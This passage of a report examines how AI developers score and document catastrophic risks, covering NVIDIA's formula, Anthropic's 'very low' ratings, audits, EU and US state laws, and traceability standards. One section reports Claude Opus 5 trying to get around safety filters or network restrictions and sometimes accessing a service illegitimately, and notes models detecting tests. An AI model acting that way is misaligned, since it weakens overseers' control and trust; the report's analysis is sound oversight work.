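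Frequency also has a narrow range. A "high probability" hazard counts only four times as much as a "very low probability" one, whereas the top likelihood level on the hypothetical company's scale is at least 500 times as probable as the bottom one. Under NVIDIA's method, a very improbable catastrophe like risk C can score at most 16 points (1 × 4 × 4), the same as a frequent nuisance that is intermittent, rapid, hard to detect and uniform (4 × 2 × 2).

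Simkin and colleagues include a template that shows engineers how to document a hazard. The example hazard, a model that produces disinformation, scores 49 initially and 5 after three controls. The table of values cannot produce 49, because the sums in brackets can only be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, and no combination of these with a frequency from 1 to 4 gives a score between 48 and 64.

Suppose the 49 should be 48. The template says that blocking toxic prompts reduces likelihood, limiting the rate of requests slows the onset, and a watermark makes the output easier to detect. Duration and predictability stay as they were. One way to get from 48 to 5 is then:

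- before: 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48
- after: 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5

The only other way also requires the frequency to fall from 4 to 1, so the prompt filter would have to reduce a high probability of disinformation to a very low one. That is a strong claim about a filter, but an engineer who copied the template would never have to write it down, because the form has boxes for the two totals but not for the five components.

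The example may be purely illustrative, and NVIDIA relies on the score less than the formula suggests. A separate rating from 1 to 5, based on a model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, determines who has to approve the model. At level 5, for example, an independent committee must do so. Simkin and colleagues also write that the exact size of a single risk offers little insight and that comparisons between risks and models are more useful, but these comparisons have all the weaknesses of the scores. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models when it published the framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophes. Ignoring the number of victims matters less for such domain-specific risks, but it would make the score a poor basis for assessing the cyber attacks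 and weapons of mass destruction that the framework also lists.

### Anthropic's "very low"

Anthropic also publishes reasoning outside its framework. With every new model it releases a system card, a long report on tests of that model. At longer intervals it publishes a Risk Report covering all its models. It issued the first of these under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, too late for the SaferAI study, which excludes such reports in any case. Readers can try to follow the reasons for the ratings in these documents, but they have no arithmetic to check because the ratings are words.

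Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rates overall alignment risk as "very low". This is roughly the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems acts against its developer's intentions in a way that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely. The card's summary gives no probability range for "very low", but it does give reasons for the rating. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated "very low". Opus 5 also shows no new worrying tendencies, and its ability to act covertly does not make Anthropic less confident in the assessment.

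So the rating depends on an earlier rating. The card also cites a risk update for a still earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and argues that Opus 5 does not raise the risk above the level found there. An outsider who wants to know why the risk is "very low" also has to read that update and decide whether its arguments still apply.

Inheriting a rating is sensible if the new model really is no more dangerous, and it avoids repeating a long argument. As with the baseline ratings for federal buildings, somebody has to explain why the old rating still fits. But any mistake in the first assessment passes to every later one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this kind of objection to the card for that earlier model, which also inherited the risk profile of Mythos Preview. It argues that the card is sometimes more reassuring than its evidence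 allows, for example because models may notice that they are being tested and because the AI judges that grade their behaviour are very similar to them. It does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

A rating of "very low" can also stay the same when the risk increases. In 2025 Anthropic described the risk of harmful autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4 as very low but not completely negligible, and it used nearly the same words about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, calls alignment risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. A table of the ratings alone would show no change in a year.

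Some of the evidence behind the Opus 5 rating is fairly precise. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked (fewer than 1,000 in every 10 million). Anthropic reports that these attempts served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own, and that the rate was similar for Claude Mythos 5. But no rule connects 0.01% to "very low", so another assessor could accept the figure and choose a different word.

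The card's judgement about biological weapons is easier to trace, but there is little evidence for this important conclusion. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It concludes that Opus 5 could not, and that Mythos 5 is stronger in this area. On the automated tests, however, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Anthropic relied partly on a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs. In one, it gave up on half of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it got stuck checking its own work and delivered nothing.

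That makes three runs in total, including one by the comparison model. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale. It also says it ran only automated tests, with no human participants, because Opus 5 does not advance beyond Mythos 5. The conclusion that Opus 5 is weaker therefore helped to justify collecting less evidence about Opus 5. This isn't quite circular, since the protein experiment is separate evidence. A reviewer would still want to know when Anthropic reached the conclusion and what it knew then, and the card at least includes enough information to raise the question.

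Comparing ratings between cards takes care because Anthropic applies similar words to different sets of risks. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic (2026) calls the catastrophic risks from deploying the model "low", a rating that covers biological weapons and automated AI research as well as misalignment. In the Opus 5 card, it uses "low but still not negligible" for the risk that the model helps people make known chemical or biological weapons. Someone who saw "low" for Opus 4.8 in May and "very low" for Opus 5 in July might conclude that the danger had fallen, but the two ratings cover different sets of risks.

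The same caution applies to Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, whose card reportedly puts misalignment risk at "low". This would be an increase from "very low" if both ratings cover the same kind of event, account for the same safeguards and use the same threshold between "very low" and "low". The reason for an increase matters more than the rating itself, because a more capable model, a real incident or a loss of confidence in the tests could each justify it, and each would call for a different response. The change is traceable if the card includes the reason and the evidence for it.

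The blogger Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July, and he thinks that gap has become long given the current pace of development. Readers therefore need to check the evidence's cut-off date as well as the publication date.

### What outsiders would need to see

SaferAI's reviewers found that developers do not publish likelihood and severity scores for their risk models, but this does not show whether developers have estimated them privately. The reviewers acknowledge that a company with good internal practice and a thin framework can score below one with weak practice and a detailed framework. Still, unpublished documents may not contain the estimates either. GAO could read the American agencies' unpublished assessments, and nearly all of them contained no likelihoods.

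In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) examined ten model cards, half praised in earlier research and half for models that were popular at the time. Six included some assessment of the risks of using the model, but none explained what the developer had done to make the model auditable. The sample is small, and most of the developers were not those with the most dangerous systems.

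Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. A full record for risk C would describe which steps of an attack the model makes easier and which safeguards are weakest, and no one should publish that. One solution is to show the full record to a chosen outsider. Anthropic blacked out passages in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which contains the rating for Opus 4. It showed the full text to an internal review team and to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. It later edited the report in response to their reviews.

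An arrangement like this lets a reader trust that the redacted passages do not hide a gap in the argument, provided the reviewer is independent and free to report one. METR could read all of Anthropic's report, but this would not have revealed evidence that Anthropic had left out. Only an auditor who also started from the test results and incident logs, and checked them against the report, would find such omissions.

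Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the access this would take. They argue that publishing more cannot be enough, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Auditors should be able to interview staff and see a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company allocates computing power, and its governance records. How much they see depends on the scope of the audit and how certain its conclusions have to be. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

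Governance records and interviews may well be the most useful items on that list for tracing a risk rating. Access to the model lets an auditor repeat a test, but it doesn't show who decided that the result meant "very low" risk, which objections that person heard, or whether an earlier draft gave a different rating.

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the second, which they propose as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, for technical and organisational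 reasons. At the lower levels, auditors work from logs that the company gives them, so the level of the audit limits how reliable a traced score can be.

They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, because a model can change within days. For example, a finding that "very low" is justified might lapse when the company gives the model access to a new internal system.

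Some of the paper's authors belong to organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and SaferAI, which would probably get work from a growing market for audits. To address conflicts of interest, the paper calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The unredacted audit report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might get a summary. With a summary, most readers still couldn't trace a rating themselves, but they would know who had tried, what access they had, and whether they succeeded.

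## What present rules require AI developers to document

Anthropic rates catastrophic risks in words, and no current law requires it to add a probability. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws on how the largest AI developers assess such risks, but none clearly requires a written reason for each likelihood or impact score. The most demanding rules are in a European code of practice, which companies can choose to sign.

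The rules differ on whether a developer must estimate each risk, record its reasons, and show how uncertain the estimate is or how much the result depends on it. They also differ on how long the developer must keep the records and who may see them.

### Which rules bind whom

The EU's AI Act has two sets of duties that matter for risk scores. The first covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or an AI component in a medical device. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must run a risk management system (Article 9), write technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) and keep it (Article 18). An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has postponed these duties on the grounds that the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. According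 to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*, an annotated copy of that article, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The other set has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four duties in Article 55: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine providers of these models began in August 2026. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns the four duties into detailed measures. The experts who led the drafting call the Code a "voluntary tool" in a statement on the Future of Life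 Institute's website, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The rules that apply to each of the hypothetical company's three risks depend on whether the risk comes from a model or a system. The catastrophic attack (risk C) is a risk of the model, so it comes under Article 55 and, if the company signs it, the Code. The coding agent (risk A) and the chatbot (risk B) are systems, and they are high-risk only if the company intends them for a listed use such as recruitment. No AI-specific rule in Europe is therefore likely to require a record for risk A, although its band could easily be wrong.

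The EU AI Act also covers providers outside the EU, including American companies, if people use their systems' output in the EU (text of the Act in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the relevant duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois uses the same revenue threshold for its audit requirement.

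California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. Its disclosure and whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027 and its safety framework and audit requirements on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

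All three laws concern catastrophes. California and New York set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Of the company's three risks, only C is large enough to be covered.

The remaining instruments are voluntary. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which does not affect the passages discussed here. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have three relevant standards. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for managing AI, and a company can hire a certifier to confirm that it meets them. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives advice on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) on assessing how an AI system affects people. Any of these instruments can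 become binding if a customer writes it into a contract.

European standards bodies have also been drafting a standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, to support Article 9. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. This presumption does not apply to drafts, and their wording can change, so prEN 18228 is not in the table.

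| Instrument | Estimate the risk? | Record reasons? | Show uncertainty or sensitivity? | Keep records for how long? | Who may see them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes | Unclear for a single score | No | 10 years | National authorities |
| EU Code, safety chapter (companies that sign) | Yes, probability and severity | Yes, at least for accepting the risk | Uncertainty yes, sensitivity in part | At least 10 years | The EU's AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
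| California SB 53 (binding since January 2026) | An assessment, but no probability | Only for framework changes and redactions | No | 5 years, redacted passages only | Public and state see summaries |
| New York RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, with more detail on method | No | As in California | As in California; the state may share its summaries with other agencies |
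| Illinois SB 315 (binding from January 2027, audits from 2028) | As in California | Mostly as in California | Not a listed framework topic | Separate rules for audit results | Also an independent auditor |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Yes, likelihood and magnitude | The data behind the estimate | Uncertainty of measurements | No set period | The company decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary, with certificate) | Yes, likelihood "where applicable" | The process and the results | No | The company decides | The certifier |
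| ISO/IEC 23894 (voluntary advice) | Yes | Yes | Both | The company decides | The company decides |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (voluntary advice) | Mainly impact | The assessment and its approval | No set test | The company decides | The company decides |

### Estimating the risk

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, an unofficial copy, inserts this definition into the text of the article. Article 9 requires providers to estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. A provider must therefore consider both probability and severity, but it may use numbers, words or its own formula.

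*Article 9* is stricter about tests than about risk scores. According to the European Commission's online copy, which includes the 2026 amendments, providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. The remaining risk only has to be "judged to be acceptable", and the article does not specify who judges it or against what limit.

Under Measure 3.4 of the Code, signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a score, matrix or probability distribution, or in another adequate format. The Code's examples of acceptable estimates include a single word such as "moderate", a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high", and a range of percentages paired with a range of losses in euros. A reader can check the numerical ranges against later evidence far more easily than the single word.

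It is debatable how much freedom that leaves. On one reading, a company that writes "moderate" has complied, because the word is on the list. On another, the method matters too, because Measure 3.4 also requires estimation methods that are at least state of the art, and the opening principles in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allow a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The two readings are compatible if "moderate" is only the label on a careful estimate. A company that wrote the word without making such an estimate would probably be in breach, but an outsider who saw only the word could not tell.

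The state laws barely mention probability. SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Capability is only part of a likelihood. For C, a capability test measures how much the model could help an attacker, but a developer can meet its California duties without estimating how likely a capable group is to try or to succeed.

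The definition of catastrophic risk implicitly involves probability, because the risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law does not quantify "material". The expert panel's median for C was 0.08% a year, and a company could argue that a probability this low is immaterial. It could also be argued that materiality depends on the size of the harm as well as its likelihood, and a 0.08% annual chance of a $1 billion loss is an expected loss of $800,000 a year. The second reading is more convincing, since a law about rare catastrophes would achieve little if rare events did not count. A company that relied on the first reading would at least need to have estimated the probability.

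NIST's framework is more direct than any of the state laws. Under MAP 5.1, organisations identify and document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, good or bad, based on expected use, past use of similar systems, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders or other data. NIST's playbook, a companion list of suggestions, recommends applying the same assessment scales to all of an organisation's AI systems. These can be as simple as red-amber-green. A "red" then means the same for every product, but the playbook's recommendation does not require the assessor to explain why a product is red.

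ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the consequences of each risk, its realistic likelihood "where applicable", and the resulting level of risk. A certifier has to decide whether "where applicable" is a sensible allowance for risks that nobody can estimate or a way for organisations to avoid estimates they find awkward.

### Writing down the reasons

The documentation rules for high-risk systems are the hardest to interpret. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include "a detailed description of the risk management system in accordance with Article 9". A provider could read this as a description of a procedure, such as who meets, which scale they use and how often they review the results. The rest of the annex supports that reading. It explicitly requires reasons elsewhere, for example "the rationale and assumptions made" for key design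 choices, and it requires test reports to be dated and signed by the person responsible. It has no similar requirement for risk estimates.

The broader reading also has good support. Article 9 defines the risk management system as a series of steps, including risk estimation, and requires the provider to document it. Article 11 adds that the documentation must let authorities assess whether the AI system complies. An authority can hardly check that a risk is acceptable if it sees only a flowchart and a score of 3. No court can have settled the question yet, because the duties have not started to apply. A cautious provider would record reasons for the scores on which its acceptance decision depends, and could defend much shorter entries for the rest.

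Providers must also document one judgement that comes before any scoring. A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though its intended use is on the sensitive list. The Omnibus confirms that the provider must then write down this assessment before release and that national authorities can request it. Without this rule, a provider could avoid the high-risk duties without recording why.

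The Code puts much more emphasis on reasons. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The report contains the risk estimates, the risk modelling results and the test results relevant to understanding the risks. The signatory must also justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision.

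The Model Report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the company from picking its best examples. Five examples are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they may show that a test measured something other than what the company reported.

A company can satisfy several rules with one set of documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. Under the California and New York laws, a developer may publish its risk summaries in a system card.

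SB 53 requires written justifications in only two cases. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and any developer that redacts passages must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The first duty would help with unexplained changes to thresholds like those reviewers noticed at xAI, but neither duty covers a change in a risk score.

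However, a developer must comply with its own framework. California can enforce a developer's promise to give written reasons for every risk score, but it can enforce little if the developer promises only to "consider relevant evidence". The law may therefore encourage developers to promise less, although a vague framework could damage their reputation.

New York's wording is slightly stronger. The New York State Legislature's Assembly version of the amending bill requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same topics. "In detail" could mean explaining the scoring method, including the scale and who applies it, or giving a longer account of the general approach. Under either reading, the developer would not have to explain a particular score, because the duty concerns how it handles risks in general. New York's financial regulator may be able to clarify the wording,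 since Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's rulemaking power under the Act as broad.

Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This rule may do more for traceability than the explicit documentation duties. If the company publishes that C is "very unlikely" and the state's Attorney General challenges the statement, the company will want to show that the statement was reasonable when published, which is much easier with a dated panel record than with recollections. Its lawyers might equally advise it to make no statement about likelihood at all.

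ISO/IEC 42001 requires records of the risk assessment process and of every assessment's results. The process must also be able to produce consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. This requirement is close to reproducibility as defined here. An organisation could meet it with a strict scoring formula and still have no record of why an assessor chose a particular input.

### Uncertainty and sensitivity

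Neither Article 9 nor Annex IV requires providers to give a range for a risk estimate or to test how changing the estimate would affect the result. A provider may therefore record a likelihood score of 3 whether its assessors are confident or guessing. The California and New York laws do not require this either, and developers decide for themselves whether to mention uncertainty in their summaries.

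Signatories to the Code must explain the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin to allow for sources of uncertainty, such as tests that fail to reveal everything the model can do. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

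The last of these is the closest thing to a sensitivity analysis in any instrument that a government can enforce, even indirectly. For C, a useful answer would be a yearly chance above 0.1%. A company might instead write "if the model's capabilities increased substantially". The Code requires these conditions to be reasonably foreseeable but does not clearly require a number, so the vaguer answer might pass. The AI Office could object that it cannot tell when such a condition has been met.

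The advice in ISO/IEC 23894 most closely matches what an outsider needs. It builds on ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, under which analysts should consider sensitivity and confidence levels. They should also document differences of opinion, biases, assumptions and the quality of their information, and tell decision-makers about them. Nearly every field in the rationale record for A has some basis in that advice. But it is only a recommendation, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

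NIST's framework recommends measures of uncertainty for test results. Unlike the binding rules, it also recommends that organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure. An entry such as "we have no estimate of how many groups would attempt this" is more informative than no entry, and it would have made the American infrastructure assessments easier to interpret.

### How long, and for whom

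Providers of high-risk systems must keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. If a system goes on sale in 2028 and injures someone in 2036, the file should still exist, but the old risk scores may not. Article 11 requires the provider to keep the documentation up to date, and Annex IV requires a description of changes to the system but not to its risk scores. A company could argue that only the current file counts, and replace an old score of 2 with a 3. An authority could answer that the earlier file was also technical documentation and must be kept for the same ten years. The second reading makes more sense if the purpose is to investigate accidents, because investigators want to know what the company believed at the time.

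The Code also requires signatories to keep supporting documents, such as descriptions of tests and safeguards, for at least ten years. They must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but they need not hold everything in one place and can compile it when the AI Office requests it. The AI Office receives the Model Report with almost no redactions. Signatories have to publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

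In California and New York, the explicit duty to keep records is much narrower. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a company that blacks out the figure "0.08%" in its transparency report must keep that figure, but this duty does not apply if the figure was never in the report.

The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 went further. It required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with wording modelled on California's. The original requirements would have preserved the evidence behind a likelihood score, though the test records would not have explained the score itself.

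State officials receive more than the public does, but only summaries. California requires large developers to send its emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York has a similar rule, but developers need the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule, and the regulator may pass the summaries to other government bodies. Both states exempt these summaries from public-records requests. An official who doubts a summary cannot use these provisions to demand the full assessment.

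Illinois is the first state to require AI developers to undergo an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* repeats several of California's framework topics word for word and requires the audit every year. This requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor must be independent and experienced, follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, and have access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Act also sets rules for reporting, keeping and publishing the audit results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same amounts as in New York.

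The effect on risk scores depends on which materials are "necessary". Latham & Watkins describe the audit as a compliance audit. If the auditor only checks whether the company followed its framework, and the framework does not mention probabilities, she would not report a missing probability. If she also has to judge whether the risk assessments support the company's conclusions, she needs the evidence, the estimates and the names of people to interview, which she can read only if somebody recorded them. Brundage and colleagues favour this broader approach and argue that auditors should be able to set their own metrics and criteria rather than only confirm those the company selected.

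Other governments may follow. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft that would make large frontier developers hire federally licensed auditors. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme.

### What the company may leave unwritten about risk C

Suppose the hypothetical company is a large frontier developer, has signed the Code, and rates C as medium based on its panel's median. The Code is the strictest instrument that applies to C, and SB 53 is the loosest binding one in force.

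| Part of the record | EU Code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of 0.08% | Needs an estimate, but "unlikely" may do | May leave out |
| Impact level 5 | Needs an estimate, but "high" may do | May leave out |
| Why likelihood 1 and not 2 | Depends on the reading | May leave out |
| Test results | Must report | Must summarise the results of its assessment |
| Assumptions about how people will use the model | Must explain | May leave out |
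| What would overturn the decision to release | Must describe | May leave out |
| Each expert's estimate, and any dissent | Probably may leave out | May leave out |
| Names of the people who chose the scores | Probably may leave out | May leave out |

In California, the risk passage of the transparency report could be as short as this invented one:

> As our framework requires, we assessed whether the model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. It did not reach our capability threshold. One outside organisation took part in the tests. We also added a filter for dangerous requests.

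The passage summarises an assessment, its result, the role of outsiders and another step taken under the framework. It probably satisfies the law if it is true and the framework promises no more, even though it contains no likelihood score to trace.

The company may not even need a written assessment behind the passage. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment but has no separate rule that the assessment itself be in writing. On a literal reading, a meeting and an accurate summary would be enough. A stricter official would say that a summary implies a fuller document, and that it is hard to follow a framework of "documented" protocols without producing any documents. A company that relied on the literal reading would also have little evidence to defend itself if somebody accused it of making a misleading statement.

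Under the Code, the company would have to write several pages about C, but it could still omit the most important comparison, between the panel's estimate of 0.08% and the 0.1% boundary of likelihood level 2. On a narrow reading, the company has to justify accepting a medium risk but can take the rating as given. On a wider reading, a justification is not "detailed" if it omits the estimate on which the rating depends. The wider reading is more persuasive for C because the estimate is so close to the boundary. The narrow reading would do little harm for a risk that would stay medium if its likelihood were ten times higher.

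The wording of the scenario can determine whether the company has to report it in California. California's definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers cyber attacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes somebody's control. If C is an attack on a power grid by criminals who direct the model at every step, it appears to fall outside the definition, however many people it harms. The company could then leave C out of its California report. The Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of cyber attacks, so C would still need an estimate in Europe.

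## What a documentation standard for traceable scores would require

No AI law now in force clearly requires a developer to explain why it scored a risk 1 and not 2, but a technical standard could. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offers to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. It does not want to impose requirements itself. Experts in several other fields have worked under similar rules for decades, with mixed results.

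### Traceable accounts in climate science

The IPCC attaches phrases such as "high confidence" to its findings about climate change. In 2000 Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote guidance that asked IPCC authors for a "traceable account" of how they had reached each estimate. The request had limited effect. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and found that it had assigned high confidence to statements with little evidence. One such statement was that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. The council recommended that lead authors give a traceable account of every rating and use numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence.

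A mistake about glaciers had helped to prompt the review. The panel's 2007 report gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the same rate. It cited a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken the date from a magazine article. Anyone who followed the citation could see how weak the support was, but critics did so only after publication.

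New guidance followed in 2010. Under it, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, combine the two into one of five confidence levels, and explain the rating in the chapter. In a 2017 review of its use, Katharine Mach, Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues, some of whom had helped to write the guidance, found that author teams still applied it unevenly, and proposed a simpler version. For a 2020 paper, Scott Janzwood studied three later special reports and interviewed authors, who still differed over when to use the confidence scale and when to use the likelihood scale. Both papers focus on how people used the terms, so they are weak evidence on whether an outsider can trace a rating back to its basis.

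The US National Climate Assessment takes a more practical approach, ending each chapter with traceable accounts of its key messages. These accounts have fixed headings for the evidence base, the major uncertainties, and the reasons for the confidence and likelihood ratings. The headings make it easy to see when reasons are missing, though readers may still find the reasons poor.

### Medical devices and earthquakes

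ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires a manufacturer to keep a risk management file. A reader must be able to trace each hazard to its risk analysis, the decision on whether the risk is acceptable, the safeguards and the proof that they work, and the judgement on the remaining risk. The file can consist of pointers to other documents if the manufacturer can assemble those documents promptly. It must include the scale for probability and severity, the date of the analysis and who carried it out.

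The standard also covers harms whose probability nobody can estimate. For these harms, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences and applies acceptance criteria that it set in advance. Under the same rule, the hypothetical company could state that it cannot estimate the probability of risk C, a catastrophic attack with a model's help, and that answer would affect its decision.

The file mostly links hazards forward to safeguards. The traceability clause does not itself require a manufacturer to explain why it rated a probability "remote" and not "occasional". A manufacturer could therefore connect every hazard to a tested safeguard and still have scores that nobody can explain. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the files are confidential and there is little public evidence of how well manufacturers keep them.

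The most demanding rules on expert judgement come from earthquake engineering. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, each estimated earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their average results for the same sites differed widely, and Livermore's depended heavily on one of its five experts on ground shaking. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), led by Robert Budnitz, concluded in 1997 that many of the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical.

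SSHAC's procedure gives people separate roles. Proponents argue for a particular model of how earthquakes behave, and resource experts present data. Evaluators must consider all the defensible models, including those they dislike, and document the weight they give each one. At the two most demanding of the four levels, a peer review panel follows the project as it happens and reviews both the process and the science, so it can object while the evaluators can still make changes. A reviewer who first sees a finished risk score the week before a launch has much less influence.

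After the Fukushima accident, American regulators asked nuclear plants in the western United States to use the procedure. In Switzerland, its use led to a dispute. A study at the procedure's highest level, completed in 2004, gave higher hazards than earlier work. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, attacked its treatment of expert opinion the next year, and members of the original committee defended their method. The plant operators then paid for a refinement project that ran from 2008 to 2013. With good records, the two sides could argue about specific steps, but the records could not settle the argument. Observation could not settle it either, because engineers care about shaking that might occur only once in 10,000 years.

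### Eight requirements for an AI developer

Two recent AI documents contain further elements of such a standard. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces benchmark results to their exact source. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), a set of guidelines for documenting the risks of training runs, includes written dissents and tamper-proof records.

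The table combines these sources into requirements that an auditor could check. Details marked "Inferred" go beyond the named sources and follow from the failures in earlier audits and experiments.

| Requirement | Evidence an auditor would ask for | Failure it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scales, with a number, a period and a version for every level | The scale in force on the date of the score | A 3 changes its meaning from one year to the next | ISO 14971 for keeping the scale on file; numbers and versions inferred |
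| One record per score, with a named author | Records for a random sample and for every impact score of 5 | Nobody can explain the score | Climate accounts for reasons, ISO 14971 for names; ruling out neighbouring levels inferred |
| Linked evidence, with model version and date | The test file itself, opened from the link | A score rests on tests of a different model | ISO 14971 for links, Reuel and colleagues for exact paths; a date on every item inferred |
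| Preserved dissent | Individual estimates, objections and dated replies | A consensus hides a serious disagreement | SSHAC for alternative views, OpenAI for written dissent; coded individual estimates from Cooke's studies |
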